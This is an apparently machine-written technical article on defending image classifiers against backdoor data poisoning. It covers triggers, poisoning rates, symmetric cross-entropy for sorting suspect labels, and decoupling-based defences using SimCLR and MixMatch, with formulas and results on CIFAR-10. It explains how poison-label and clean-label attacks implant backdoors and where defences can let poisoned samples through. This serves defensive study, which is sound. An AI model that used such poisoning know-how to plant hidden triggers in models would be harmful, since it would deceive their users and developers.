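# Restoring accuracy after backdoor removal with semi-supervised fine-tuning and noise-robust losses

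## Poisoned training data and the accuracy that a defence costs

A backdoor attack on a machine-learning model is a kind of data poisoning in which someone who supplies training data alters a small part of it. The trained model then behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer the attacker chose whenever an input carries a secret mark. These attacks are usually tested on image classifiers, which are neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. The literature is large, and *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark that compares attacks and defences under the same conditions, covers 20 attacks and 32 defences and reports 11,492 pairings of the two.

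Many defences disable the backdoor, but most of them also make the classifier somewhat less accurate on clean images, and researchers disagree about how to avoid that loss. One approach keeps every training image, removes the labels that look doubtful, and continues training with semi-supervised methods, which can learn from unlabelled images. It often identifies the doubtful labels using a loss function designed for datasets with many labelling mistakes. Other approaches discard the doubtful images, train the network to forget them, or leave the data alone and repair the trained model.

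### One poisoned dataset

CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) poison it by pasting a 2×2-pixel square onto 2,500 training images (5%) and changing the labels of all 2,500 to "cat" (class 3). After ordinary training on this mixture, a ResNet-18 (an image network of modest size) correctly classifies 94.92% of the unaltered test images. When the square is pasted onto test images of other classes, the network classifies all of them as cats.

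The square is the *trigger*, "cat" is the *target label*, and the 5% is the *poisoning rate*. The *backdoor* is the rule the network has learned from the data, that an image with the square is a cat. Because all the poisoned images are labelled "cat", about a third of the training images with that label carry the square. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) found in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* that even at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, or 250 images, four of six attacks on CIFAR-10 came close to a perfect success rate.

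The same researchers measured how fast a network learns the hidden rule. Training lowers a network's *loss*, a number that is large when the output disagrees with the label and near zero when the two agree. In six of nine attacks, the average loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data, while the loss on ordinary images fell steadily. This is unsurprising, since the square is a simpler clue to the label than the features of a real cat.

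A trigger does not have to be a patch. Let $G$ be the function that turns a clean image $x$ into a triggered one. In the "blended" attack, $G(x) = (1-\lambda)x + \lambda t$, where $t$ is a second picture and $\lambda$ sets how strongly it shows through. Huang and colleagues use a Hello Kitty image at $\lambda = 0.1$. Another common attack, WaNet, warps the image slightly without adding anything to it.

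The case above is a *poison-label* (or "dirty-label") attack, because the poisoned samples have false labels, so the images labelled "cat" include trucks and ships. In a *clean-label* attack, the attacker adds the trigger to images that really do belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. Since a network could learn the class from the images' natural features and ignore the trigger, the attacker usually distorts the images first to make those features harder to use. Huang and colleagues treat a quarter of the target class this way, 2.5% of the whole dataset, and the attack then succeeds about 99% of the time, although they note that clean-label attacks are generally weaker and sometimes fail. A defence that looks for false labels will not find the poisoned samples in a clean-label attack, because their labels are correct.

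### Two measurements

Two numbers describe a classifier $C$ after an attack or a defence. *Benign accuracy* is the share of ordinary test images that it classifies correctly:

$$\mathrm{BA} = \Pr_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{test}}}\{C(x) = y\}$$

*Attack success rate* is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the target label $y_t$, counted only over images whose true class $y$ is something else:

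$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{test}}}\{C(G(x)) = y_t \mid y \neq y_t\}$$

The condition at the end is there because a cat with a square on it, classified as a cat, is simply a correct answer.

Attack success rate and benign accuracy mean little separately. Differentially private training adds random noise to each learning step to limit the influence of any small group of samples. In a comparison by Huang and colleagues, it cut the attack success rate from 100% to 14.56%, but it also cut benign accuracy to 44.24%. Even a clean classifier can have an attack success rate above zero, because it misclassifies some images as the target class. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) reports rates between 0.6% and 4.5% for CIFAR-10 models trained on data with at most ten poisoned images, after excluding any model above 5%. A defended model with a rate of 1% or 2% may therefore have no backdoor left.

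### What the defender has to work with

In most of this literature, the attacker can change the training set at will but nothing else. The defender chooses the network, the loss and the training schedule, but trains on data from someone else, such as collected or purchased images. The defender does not know the trigger, the target label or the poisoning rate, and may not know whether the data is poisoned.

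Some defenders also hold a few samples that they have verified by hand. Huang and colleagues assume none, and so do Li and colleagues. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) assumes ten verified images per class, which is 100 for CIFAR-10. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) assumes 30 per class, which is 300 for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has the same 50,000 training images but a hundred classes, so 30 per class is 3,000 images, or 6% of the size of the training set. Methods that repair a finished model commonly get 5%. A comparison of two defences is hard to interpret if it ignores these differences.

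Gao and colleagues call the repair methods "post-processing" defences and distinguish them from "training-time" defences, which try to train a clean model directly on the poisoned data. Here *purification* covers both kinds and means any step, in the data or in the model, that prevents or removes the backdoor.

### Learning when the labels are in doubt

Three ideas from outside security recur in these defences.

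*Label noise* means wrong labels in a dataset, whatever their cause. A large network can memorise wrong labels, so researchers have designed noise-robust losses, which reduce the influence of wrong labels on training. Huang and colleagues use symmetric cross-entropy, which adds a reversed copy to the standard cross-entropy loss, and Gao and colleagues follow them. Poison-label attacks also produce label noise, but the mislabelled examples all share a visible mark. A network that learns to detect the mark can fit the wrong labels easily, and they no longer look like mistakes.

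*Self-supervised learning* means learning features from images without labels. Huang and colleagues use SimCLR, which makes two altered copies of each image by cropping, flipping, blurring and changing the colours, and trains the network to represent the two copies alike and other images differently. After ordinary training, the poisoned images formed a separate cluster inside the network. After SimCLR they lay close to images of their true class, so a truck with a square on it was among the other trucks. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the alterations, which damage the trigger, and to the absence of labels, which means the network cannot learn to link the trigger to "cat". A classifier built on these features gives the poisoned truck a high loss because its features match a truck but its label is "cat". Li and colleagues observed the opposite, with poisoned samples having the *lowest*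 loss, so a defender has to know how the network was trained before interpreting a sample's loss.

*Semi-supervised learning* trains a network on both labelled and unlabelled data. Typically the network guesses a label for each unlabelled image, called a *pseudo-label*, and trains on that guess. MixMatch, the method that most of the work here relies on, refines these guesses and blends labelled and unlabelled samples. It was designed for people who can collect many images but label only a few. A defender against poisoning has a label for every image but trusts only some of the labels, so the images with trusted labels become the *trusted set*, and the rest have their labels removed and become the *suspect set*.

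### Where the accuracy goes

Deleting only the poisoned samples barely lowers benign accuracy. When Yang and colleagues did this to CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on the remainder, its benign accuracy averaged 94.87%, against 94.97% for the same network trained on the original, unpoisoned data. Real defenders lose more accuracy because they do not know which samples to delete and use less precise methods instead.

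Losing a few percentage points of benign accuracy can nearly double a classifier's error rate on ordinary images. Neural attention distillation repairs a backdoored model by using a briefly retrained copy of it as a teacher. In the CIFAR-10 case above, it brought the attack success rate down to 1.20%, but benign accuracy fell from 94.92% to 90.47%. The share of ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong therefore rose from 5.1% to 9.5%.

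Freezing layers is one source of lost accuracy. Huang and colleagues first train the body of the network without labels, then freeze it while they train the last few layers to classify, so that the poisoned labels cannot change it. With the standard loss, the model at this stage reached 82.25% accuracy in the same case, more than twelve percentage points below the undefended model. The body has learned features that make two crops of one photograph look alike, which are not quite the features that separate cats from dogs, and it cannot adjust them once it is frozen.

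Pruning lowers accuracy in a different way. Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on verified clean images, on the theory that the backdoor occupies them, and then trains the remaining network on the same images. Some of the removed neurons also help classify clean inputs. Xu and colleagues ran fine-pruning on models that had no backdoor, and accuracy fell by 3.79 points when the defender held 1% of the clean data, against 0.28 points with all of it. The procedure itself causes this loss, and more clean data reduces it. Other defences also lower accuracy. In their comparison of eight defences on the patch attack, seven took between 0.13 and 5.70 points from a practically unpoisoned model, and the eighth severely reduced its accuracy.

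Defences that filter the training data lose accuracy when they discard correct samples along with the bad ones. In an experiment in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), a detector scored how unusual each sample was within its own class, and a rule then deleted the 2,728 samples with the highest scores across the whole dataset. Of these, 2,372 lay outside the class that held 1,499 of the 1,500 poisoned samples, because the scores were not comparable between classes and the rule deleted more from classes whose scores ran higher. Deleting the same number of samples from the right class alone raised the share of poison caught from 23.3% to 80.5%. Yang and colleagues compared nine detectors on CIFAR-10 and found that the average share of clean samples wrongly flagged ranged from zero to about 20%, or nearly ten thousand images. The detector with the zero rate missed most of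 the poison.

Some kinds of clean sample are more likely to be lost in this way than others. Gao and colleagues describe *clean hard samples*, correctly labelled images that the current model still gets wrong and whose loss is as high as that of a poisoned sample. A defender who deletes high-loss samples also deletes these, though they are probably the images the network could still learn most from. Deleting low-loss samples instead tends to remove easy clean images, especially those of the target class. With a poorer sorting rule, the defence in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) lost too many benign samples. It still removed the WaNet backdoor, but benign accuracy fell from 93.56% to 84.07%.

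### What to do with a suspect sample

A defence can keep a suspect image and drop only its label. Huang and colleagues argue for this because a poisoned sample still contains useful information without its label. Gao and colleagues agree, and add a better way to recover clean hard samples for the trusted set. Keeping the images makes most sense when the sorting is coarse. Huang and colleagues trust only the half of the training set with the lowest loss, and say they do not aim to separate poisoned from benign samples accurately. In the CIFAR-10 case, that leaves 25,000 images in the suspect set, of which at most 2,500 are poisoned. At least nine in ten of the deleted labels were therefore correct, and discarding the images as well would lose nearly half of the clean data.

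Some defences discard the samples they identify as poisoned. Zhao and Wressnegger, who use no verified data, and Yang and colleagues, who use a little, think ordinary training on the remaining data is sufficient if the sorting is accurate enough. Li and colleagues had warned that a defender who filters a clean dataset may discard a lot of valuable data.

Li and colleagues prefer to unlearn the poison. They isolate the 1% of the dataset that the network learned suspiciously fast, then raise the loss on those samples while training continues normally on the rest. They accept that most of the poison may stay in the other 99%. Gao and colleagues object that unlearning poisoned images can also destroy useful features, since an image of a truck with a square added still has most of the truck's features.

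One option is to ignore the training sample and repair the model. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, who introduced fine-pruning in 2018, and the researchers who developed later masking and distillation methods hold that a small set of verified images is enough to clean a model that has already learned the backdoor. This is the only one of these options available to someone who receives a finished model and never sees the training data.

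## Using noise-robust losses to decide which labels to trust

A defender who sorts a training set into trusted and suspect samples needs a score for each sample, usually its loss. Huang et al. and Gao et al. both compute this loss with symmetric cross-entropy (SCE) because, they say, it enlarges the difference between poisoned and clean samples.

If a defender ranks samples with a given model and keeps the half with the lowest loss, symmetric cross-entropy (SCE) and standard cross-entropy select the same samples. Any benefit from SCE must therefore come from training the model with it before the ranking. In published tests, that training gave a large gain on only one of four attacks.

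### Cross-entropy and its reverse

The last layer of a classifier produces one score $z_k$ for each of the $K$ classes, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ that add up to 1. The label is a list $q$ with a 1 at the labelled class and a 0 everywhere else (a "one-hot" label). The standard training loss, *cross-entropy*, compares the two lists:

$$\ell_{ce} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \log p_k = -\log p$$

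Here $p$ without a subscript is the probability the network gives to the labelled class. The other terms vanish because their $q_k$ is zero.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, added a second loss in which the lists change places:

$$\ell_{rce} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log q_k$$

They reason that when labels are noisy, $q$ may be wrong and the network's own output may be closer to the truth, so the loss should count the mismatch in both directions. The formula as it stands is unusable, because a one-hot label is mostly zeros and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Wang and colleagues therefore set $\log 0$ equal to a negative constant $A$, which is −4 in their main experiments. The labelled class then contributes nothing, since $\log 1 = 0$, and every other class contributes $-A$ times its probability:

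$$\ell_{rce} = -A\sum_{k \neq y} p_k = -A(1-p)$$

This *reverse cross-entropy* falls linearly from $-A$ to zero as $p$, the probability the network gives the label, rises from 0 to 1. Cross-entropy, in contrast, grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. With $A = -2$, reverse cross-entropy equals the mean absolute error (MAE), the sum of the absolute differences between $p_k$ and $q_k$.

*Symmetric cross-entropy* is the weighted sum of the two:

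$$\ell_{sce} = \alpha\,\ell_{ce} + \beta\,\ell_{rce}$$

For CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues choose $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, so the reverse term dominates. For CIFAR-100, where networks converge slowly, they choose $\alpha = 6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, so the loss is mostly ordinary cross-entropy. Huang and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$ on every dataset.

### What a symmetric loss guarantees

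The theory behind the reverse term comes from Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*. They call a loss symmetric if, for any output of the network, its values over all $K$ possible labels add up to the same constant $C$. Reverse cross-entropy passes this test:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} -A(1-p_k) = -A(K-1)$$

With ten classes and $A = -4$, the sum of reverse cross-entropy over all ten labels is always 36. The sum for cross-entropy varies with the network's prediction. It is 23.0 when the network gives each class a probability of 0.1, and 41.5 when it gives 0.91 to one class and 0.01 to each of the others. The sum for SCE also varies, because SCE contains cross-entropy. The "symmetric" in its name refers to the exchange of $p$ and $q$, not to a constant sum.

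To see what symmetry buys, suppose a careless annotator replaces each label with probability $\eta$ by one of the other $K-1$ labels, chosen at random. For an image of true class $y$, write $L_y$ for the loss against the true label. The losses against all the other labels add up to $C - L_y$, so the expected loss against the noisy label is

$$(1-\eta)L_y + \frac{\eta}{K-1}(C - L_y) = \left(1 - \frac{\eta K}{K-1}\right)L_y + \frac{\eta C}{K-1}$$

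The last term does not depend on the classifier. If $\eta$ is below $1 - 1/K$, the factor in front of $L_y$ is positive, so the classifier with the lowest average loss on the clean labels also has the lowest on the noisy ones. For CIFAR-10 the limit is 90%, where the annotator's labels hold no information about the images.

The guarantee applies to the best possible classifier on unlimited data, and training does not reach that classifier. Ghosh and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 60% of the labels randomised. Its accuracy fell from 78.1% with either loss to 30.8% with cross-entropy and 53.3% with MAE. MAE also trains slowly, because its gradient shrinks almost to nothing on samples whose label the network gives a very low probability. Wang and colleagues found that reverse cross-entropy alone did not overfit the wrong labels but also converged slowly, so they keep a little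 cross-entropy in the mixture. With 60% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, the mixture reached 80.07% accuracy, compared with 66.62% for cross-entropy alone.

SCE is one of several compromises of this kind. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, describe a family of losses that trade the robustness of MAE against the better fit of cross-entropy. The best known is *generalised cross-entropy*:

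$$\ell_{gce} = \frac{1 - p^{\,r}}{r}, \qquad 0 < r \le 1$$

As $r$ approaches zero, this loss becomes cross-entropy, and at $r = 1$ it is $1-p$, which is MAE up to a factor of two.

### Why a trigger breaks the assumption

Ghosh and colleagues extend the guarantee to two less regular kinds of noise, provided the best classifier has zero loss on clean data. In the first, the error rate can vary from image to image but must stay below $1 - 1/K$ for every image, and the wrong labels must be spread evenly over the classes. In the second, the error rate can depend on the class and the wrong labels can concentrate on a few classes, as long as the correct label remains more common than any single wrong one.

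Neither extension covers a poison-label attack. In the CIFAR-10 case, every image with the square is falsely labeled "cat", and every image without it has the right label. The second extension assumes that nothing in the image, apart from its class, predicts whether the label is wrong, but here the square predicts it perfectly. Without that violation, the extension would easily tolerate this much noise, since only about 5% of the trucks are labeled "cat" and the rest are labeled correctly.

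A backdoored classifier that predicts "cat" whenever the square is present, and is correct otherwise, fits every label in the poisoned training set, so its loss is zero under any of these functions. A classifier that ignores the square and recognises the trucks as trucks has a reverse cross-entropy of 4 on each poisoned sample, or 0.2 on average over the training set at a 5% poisoning rate. Minimising the symmetric loss therefore leads to the backdoor, just as minimising cross-entropy does.

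*Dynamics-Aware Loss for Learning with Label Noise* (2023) proposes a loss that changes shape during training, and reports that it improves resistance to backdoors. It also compares existing losses on ordinary label noise, and the results suggest that robust losses are weakest when the mislabelled examples of a class all get the same wrong label. When 40% of all CIFAR-10 labels were random, generalised cross-entropy reached 87.33% accuracy, SCE 85.41% and cross-entropy 67.85%. When 40% of the labels in certain classes were changed to one other class (trucks to automobiles, for instance), SCE reached 77.40% and cross-entropy 74.98%, while generalised cross-entropy fell to 58.79%.

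Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by applying SCE only to the last layers, on top of frozen features learned without labels. In those features, a poisoned truck lies among the other trucks, so the last layers receive little information about the square it carries. The poison then behaves much like class-dependent noise at a rate of 5%. The theory covers this case only approximately, because it assumes zero loss on clean data and the frozen features support an accuracy of about 82%. The defense depends mostly on these features, and without them the same pipeline fails to stop the attack.

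### Three samples under two losses

The table compares three images labelled "cat": an easy cat, to which the model gives that label with probability $p = 0.9$, a clean but hard sample, such as a cat in an odd pose, at 0.3, and a poisoned truck at 0.01. It uses $A = -4$ and the weights 0.1 and 1. The two "pull" columns give the size of the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of the labelled class, which measures how hard one training step pushes the network towards that label. The pull is $1-p$ for cross-entropy and $-A\,p(1-p)$ for the reverse term.

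| Image labelled "cat" | $p$ | Cross-entropy | SCE | Pull, cross-entropy | Pull, SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cat | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Hard cat | 0.3 | 1.20 | 2.92 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Poisoned truck | 0.01 | 4.61 | 4.42 | 0.99 | 0.14 |

In the loss columns, SCE moves the hard cat closer to the poisoned truck. The hard cat's loss is about a quarter of the way from the easy cat's to the truck's under cross-entropy, and almost two thirds of the way under SCE. The difference between the hard cat's loss and the truck's shrinks from 3.4 to 1.5. SCE does separate easy images from all the rest, but a defender who wants to recover clean hard samples needs to separate those samples from poisoned ones.

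The pull columns are more favourable. Under cross-entropy, the poisoned truck has the strongest pull of the three. Under SCE, its pull is less than a sixth of the hard cat's, so the false label influences the network much less, while the correct label on the difficult image keeps its influence.

Wang and colleagues observed the effect of this in training when they randomised 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels and looked at the cats that were still correctly labelled. A network trained with cross-entropy gave these images an average probability of around 0.5 for "cat", while one trained with SCE gave them about 0.95. Cat is one of the hardest classes in CIFAR-10, and it is also the target label in the attack used by Huang and colleagues. If this gain carried over to their setting, many correctly labelled cats would move away from the poisoned images. However, Wang and colleagues trained whole networks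 on random label noise, whereas Huang and colleagues train only the last layers on poisoned data.

### Why the lowest-loss half is the same

For a fixed model, each sample has one value of $p$, and both losses are functions of that value alone. Their slopes are

$$\frac{d\ell_{ce}}{dp} = -\frac{1}{p}, \qquad \frac{d\ell_{sce}}{dp} = -\frac{\alpha}{p} + \beta A$$

Cross-entropy decreases as $p$ increases, and so does SCE, because $A$ is negative. Sorting the dataset by either loss therefore gives the same order, and the 25,000 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest loss are the 25,000 with the highest $p$. The same holds for reverse cross-entropy, MAE and generalised cross-entropy, whatever their constants.

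Huang and colleagues train the last layers with SCE for ten epochs (passes through the data), then use SCE to split the data. In the third stage, they fine-tune the whole network with MixMatch, for 190 epochs on CIFAR-10, and repeat the SCE split after each epoch. MixMatch trains the model with cross-entropy on the labelled samples and squared error on the unlabelled ones, not with SCE, so cross-entropy would pick out exactly the same images at each of these repeated splits. SCE therefore affects the defence only through the ten epochs of training on the last layers.

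SCE has even less influence in the method of Gao and colleagues. They train with MixMatch from the start and use SCE only to select samples because, they write, it can "amplify the difference between clean samples and poisoned samples". In the first two of their three stages, they select the samples with the lowest loss, first within each class and then over the whole dataset. Amplifying a difference does not change the ranking of samples by loss, so cross-entropy would work equally well in both stages.

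The choice of loss can matter in their third stage, which compares how much each sample's loss drops. Gao and colleagues train a temporary copy of the model for one epoch on the poisoned data and trust the samples whose loss drops least, since a network learns poisoned samples fast. Suppose that during this epoch the probability of the given label rises from 0.3 to 0.6 for the hard cat and from 0.01 to only 0.2 for the poisoned truck. Cross-entropy drops by 0.69 for the cat and 3.00 for the truck, so the truck remains suspect. SCE drops by 1.27 for the cat and 1.06 for the truck, so the rule would trust the truck first. If the truck's probability instead rises to 0.99, its loss drops by more than 4 under either function, and the rule correctly distrusts it. Gao and colleagues report that the losses of poisoned samples fell to zero within the epoch, so their experiments resemble this second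 case. With a trigger that the network learns more slowly, SCE could lead the rule to trust poisoned samples first.

A defender who fits a curve to the loss distribution, or looks for a gap in it, would also get different results from the two functions, because those methods depend on the spacing between losses as well as their order.

### The tests in the decoupled defence

Huang and colleagues support their choice of SCE with a plot of loss values under the BadNets patch attack at a 20% poisoning rate. They train one model with cross-entropy and another with SCE, then rescale each model's losses to between 0 and 1. The gap between poisoned and benign samples is much wider under SCE.

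Rescaling alone can produce such a gap. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few extreme samples can push all the others towards the bottom of the rescaled axis. If the worst-fitted image in the dataset has $p$ equal to one in a million, its cross-entropy is 13.8 and its SCE is 5.4. The poisoned truck from the table is then at 0.33 on the rescaled axis under cross-entropy and at 0.82 under SCE, while the easy cat stays below 0.1 in both. The gap between the truck and the cat more than doubles, although the model and the ranking are the same. The plot may also reflect a real difference between the two trained models, but it cannot separate that difference from the effect of rescaling.

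The ablation, in which Huang and colleagues changed one part of the defence at a time, is better evidence. They froze the self-supervised features and trained the last layers on all the samples, once with each loss. The first two columns of figures in the table below give the results on CIFAR-10, and the other three give results for the complete defence with different losses in the sorting stage. Each cell gives benign accuracy, then attack success rate, in per cent.

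| Attack | Frozen features, cross-entropy | Frozen features, SCE | Full defence, SCE | Full defence, generalised cross-entropy | Full defence, active-passive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 82.25 / 5.20 | 82.34 / 5.12 | 92.41 / 0.96 | 92.93 / 0.88 | 92.95 / 1.00 |
| Blended | 81.85 / 12.19 | 82.30 / 6.24 | 92.18 / 1.73 | 93.06 / 1.27 | 92.65 / 0.78 |
| WaNet | 80.29 / 9.48 | 81.15 / 7.08 | 91.20 / 0.39 | 92.25 / 1.51 | 92.24 / 1.40 |
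| Clean-label | 82.08 / 5.87 | 81.81 / 5.43 | 91.45 / 0.34 | 91.05 / 0.15 | 91.08 / 0.14 |

On frozen features, SCE roughly halved the success rate of the blended attack, from 12.19% to 6.24%. The CIFAR-10 test set has 9,000 images that are not cats, so this drop amounts to about 535 fewer images classified as cats. The difference is about 216 images for WaNet and seven for the patch attack, and the latter is well within chance. One possible explanation, which Huang and colleagues do not test, is that the blended trigger covers the whole image and so leaves more trace in the frozen features than a 2×2 square does. False labels, which have a strong influence under cross-entropy, could then teach the classifier to associate that trace with cats.

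The ablation reports the attack success rate of the intermediate model, but the quality of the split depends on how many poisoned samples enter the trusted half. Huang and colleagues count those samples only for SCE. The lower success rate on the blended attack makes a cleaner trusted set likely, because a model that resists the trigger gives poisoned images a lower probability for their false label. Huang and colleagues do not show this directly.

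The last three columns come from an experiment in which Huang and colleagues replaced SCE with two other losses, generalised cross-entropy and *active-passive loss*. Active-passive loss is the sum of two robust losses. The active one rewards only the probability of the labelled class, while the passive one also explicitly lowers the probabilities of the other classes. Huang and colleagues use normalised cross-entropy as the active part and reverse cross-entropy as the passive part. With either replacement, benign accuracy and attack success rate each changed by about one percentage point at most. On the three poison-label attacks, both alternatives gave slightly higher accuracy than SCE.

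Huang and colleagues conclude that their defence is not sensitive to the choice among these losses, and their results support this. They do not test the full defence with plain cross-entropy, which would have shown whether it needs a noise-robust loss at all. Because SCE can influence so little of the pipeline, replacing it with cross-entropy might well make little difference for the patch attack and more for the blended one.

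Active-passive loss is the only candidate here that could change how a fixed model's samples are ranked. Its normalised cross-entropy term divides the cross-entropy for the given label by the sum of the cross-entropies for all the labels, so it also depends on the probabilities of the other classes. Suppose two images are labelled "cat". One is a blurred cat to which the model gives a probability of 0.1 for each of the ten classes. The other is a poisoned truck to which the model gives 0.982 for "truck", 0.01 for "cat" and 0.001 for each of the rest. Cross-entropy ranks the blurred cat as more trustworthy, with a loss of 2.30 against 4.61. Normalised cross-entropy ranks the truck as more trustworthy, with a loss of 0.077 against 0.100. Adding the reverse term with the usual weights restores the right order in this example, which may partly explain why the swap did no harm.

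### Newer losses for noisy labels

Work on noise-robust losses has continued, and some of it bears on sorting. Lemire Paquin and colleagues prove that every classification loss splits in exactly one way (up to constants) into a symmetric loss and a part that is the same for all labels. The symmetric part is the original loss minus its average over the classes:

$$L^{sym}(z, y) = L(z, y) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L(z, k)$$

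Applying this to cross-entropy gives the multi-class unhinged loss, $-z_y + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k z_k$, which is linear in the scores. MAE is robust because it shrinks the gradient from samples that the model gets wrong, whereas the unhinged loss is robust because it keeps a large gradient on samples that the model already gets right, which may help when training on noisy labels. As a score for sorting samples, the unhinged loss has the same weakness as normalised cross-entropy, since it gives the blurred cat a loss of 0 and the poisoned truck a loss of −1.38.

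Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, warn that a loss that tolerates label noise in theory may not do so over long training. In their experiments on CIFAR-100 and a version of it with human labelling errors, the accuracy of generalised cross-entropy and a newer active-passive combination rose quickly at first, but under several noise settings it then stalled or declined as the networks began to fit the wrong labels. A defender who sorts examples by loss should therefore do so early in training. The ten epochs that Huang and colleagues allow are short by the standards of noisy-label training.

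Hu and Ma conjecture that images of one class with different wrong labels share the same misleading features, so several wrong classes gain probability together. Their losses are designed to restrain this by comparing classes. The conjecture does not describe a backdoor, which has a single target label and whose poisoned images come from many classes and share only the trigger. Hu and Ma's experiments, like those of Lemire Paquin and colleagues, use noisy-label benchmarks.

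*Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025), a paper on language models, uses the reverse term more directly. Its system detects wrongly labelled texts and uses GPT-4o to relabel them. Since some of the new labels are also wrong, the system learns from those texts with reverse cross-entropy. Replacing it with ordinary cross-entropy lowered accuracy by between one and two percentage points in all sixteen combinations of dataset and noise. Here the robust loss is applied after sorting, to the samples whose labels remain in doubt, whereas Huang and colleagues and Gao and colleagues remove those labels and use MixMatch to guess new ones.

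## The case for keeping suspect images without their labels

Once a defender has sorted a poisoned training set into trusted and suspect samples, removing only the suspect samples' labels keeps the many clean images among them in training, whereas the simpler step of deleting the samples would lose those images. Huang and colleagues take this approach in decoupling-based backdoor defence (DBD). Their method first learns image features from all the training images without labels. It then trains a classifier on those features to rank the labels by how trustworthy they seem, and finally fine-tunes the whole network on every image, using labels for the trusted half only.

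On CIFAR-10, DBD reduced the attack success rate to below 2% but lowered benign accuracy by two to five points. Its last stage recovered about ten points of accuracy lost in the earlier stages. But that stage also unfreezes the network when it adds the unlabelled images, and a later study suggests that the images account for less than half of the gain.

### Learning features without labels

The first stage of DBD uses SimCLR, which comes from Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. SimCLR takes a batch of $N$ images and makes two altered copies of each, $2N$ in all. For each copy, the network has to pick out the other copy of the same photograph from the remaining $2N-1$. The body of the network turns every copy into a list of numbers, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns that list into a second one,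 $z$. The loss for a matching pair $i$ and $j$ is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

$\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity of two lists, and the temperature $\tau$ is a constant that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss is small when copy $i$ is more similar to copy $j$ than to any other copy. Huang and colleagues use batches of 512 images, so each copy has one match among 1,023 candidates. If all the candidates are equally similar to it, the loss is $\log 1023$, about 6.9. After training, the defender discards the projection head and keeps the body.

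This formula uses no labels, so this stage cannot link the square to "cat". The network could still learn to detect the square, because it distinguishes a poisoned image from the 95% of images without one. But a random crop can leave the square out of one copy, and then the square no longer helps to match the pair.

SimCLR also needs stronger alterations than ordinary training with labels can use. Two crops of one photograph have similar colours, and Chen and colleagues suspected that a network could match them by colour alone, so they combined cropping with heavy colour distortion. When they raised the distortion from one-eighth strength to full strength on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the accuracy of a simple classifier on frozen SimCLR features rose from 59.6% to 63.2%, while the accuracy of a network trained with labels fell from 77.0% to 75.7%. A defender who trains with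 SimCLR can therefore apply alterations that damage many triggers and also improve the features.

Features learned without labels are still worse for classification than features learned with them. When Chen and colleagues added blurring, the SimCLR features reached 64.5% accuracy, about eleven points below a network trained with labels and the same alterations. Larger networks and longer training narrow this gap, but Huang and colleagues train the body for only 100 epochs, down from 1,000 in their preliminary experiments. They want a purified body rather than a well-trained one, so the later stages have to make up the lost accuracy.

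Images poisoned by clean-label attacks scattered in the SimCLR features even though they all belong to the target class, so their scattering needs a separate explanation. Huang and colleagues attribute it to the distortions that the attacker adds to make the natural features harder to use. A distorted cat still looks like a cat to a person, but to a network the distorted cats resemble images of various other classes.

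The choice of self-supervised method seems to matter little. When MoCo-V2 or BYOL replaced SimCLR, the benign accuracy of the complete defence changed by at most 1.4 points and the attack success rate stayed at or below 1.3%.

### The trusted half

In the second stage, Huang and colleagues freeze the body, train the last layers on all the samples for ten epochs with SCE, and trust the half of the training set with the lowest loss. They see two defects in the resulting model. The frozen body cannot adapt to the classification task, and a poisoned truck image whose features lie among those of other trucks but whose label is "cat" is an outlier that disturbs the training of the last layers. The third stage is meant to fix both.

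The size of the trusted set is the only setting described in the paper as important to the method. Benign accuracy stayed relatively high with only 30% of the data, or 15,000 images, in the trusted set. According to the paper, a very large trusted set may contain enough poisoned samples to create the backdoor again.

Zhao and Wressnegger object to splitting the data by any fixed share, because the right share depends on how much of the data is poisoned. They argue that a split that adapts to the data preserves accuracy better. Their objection applies most strongly to defences that delete suspect images. In DBD, a clean image wrongly marked as suspect loses its label but stays in training, so a crude split should reduce accuracy less.

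### How MixMatch uses the suspect images

The third stage fine-tunes the whole network on CIFAR-10 for 190 epochs with MixMatch (Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues, 2019). Each training step uses equal-sized batches of trusted and suspect images, with 64 of each in DBD.

First, MixMatch uses random flips and crops, which are milder than the alterations in SimCLR, to make one altered copy of each trusted image and two of each suspect image. The network classifies both copies of each suspect image, and MixMatch averages the two sets of probabilities. Suppose the image is the poisoned truck and the only classes are truck, automobile and cat. If the network gives the copies the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the average is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

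Next, MixMatch sharpens this average, which means that it makes the guess more decisive:

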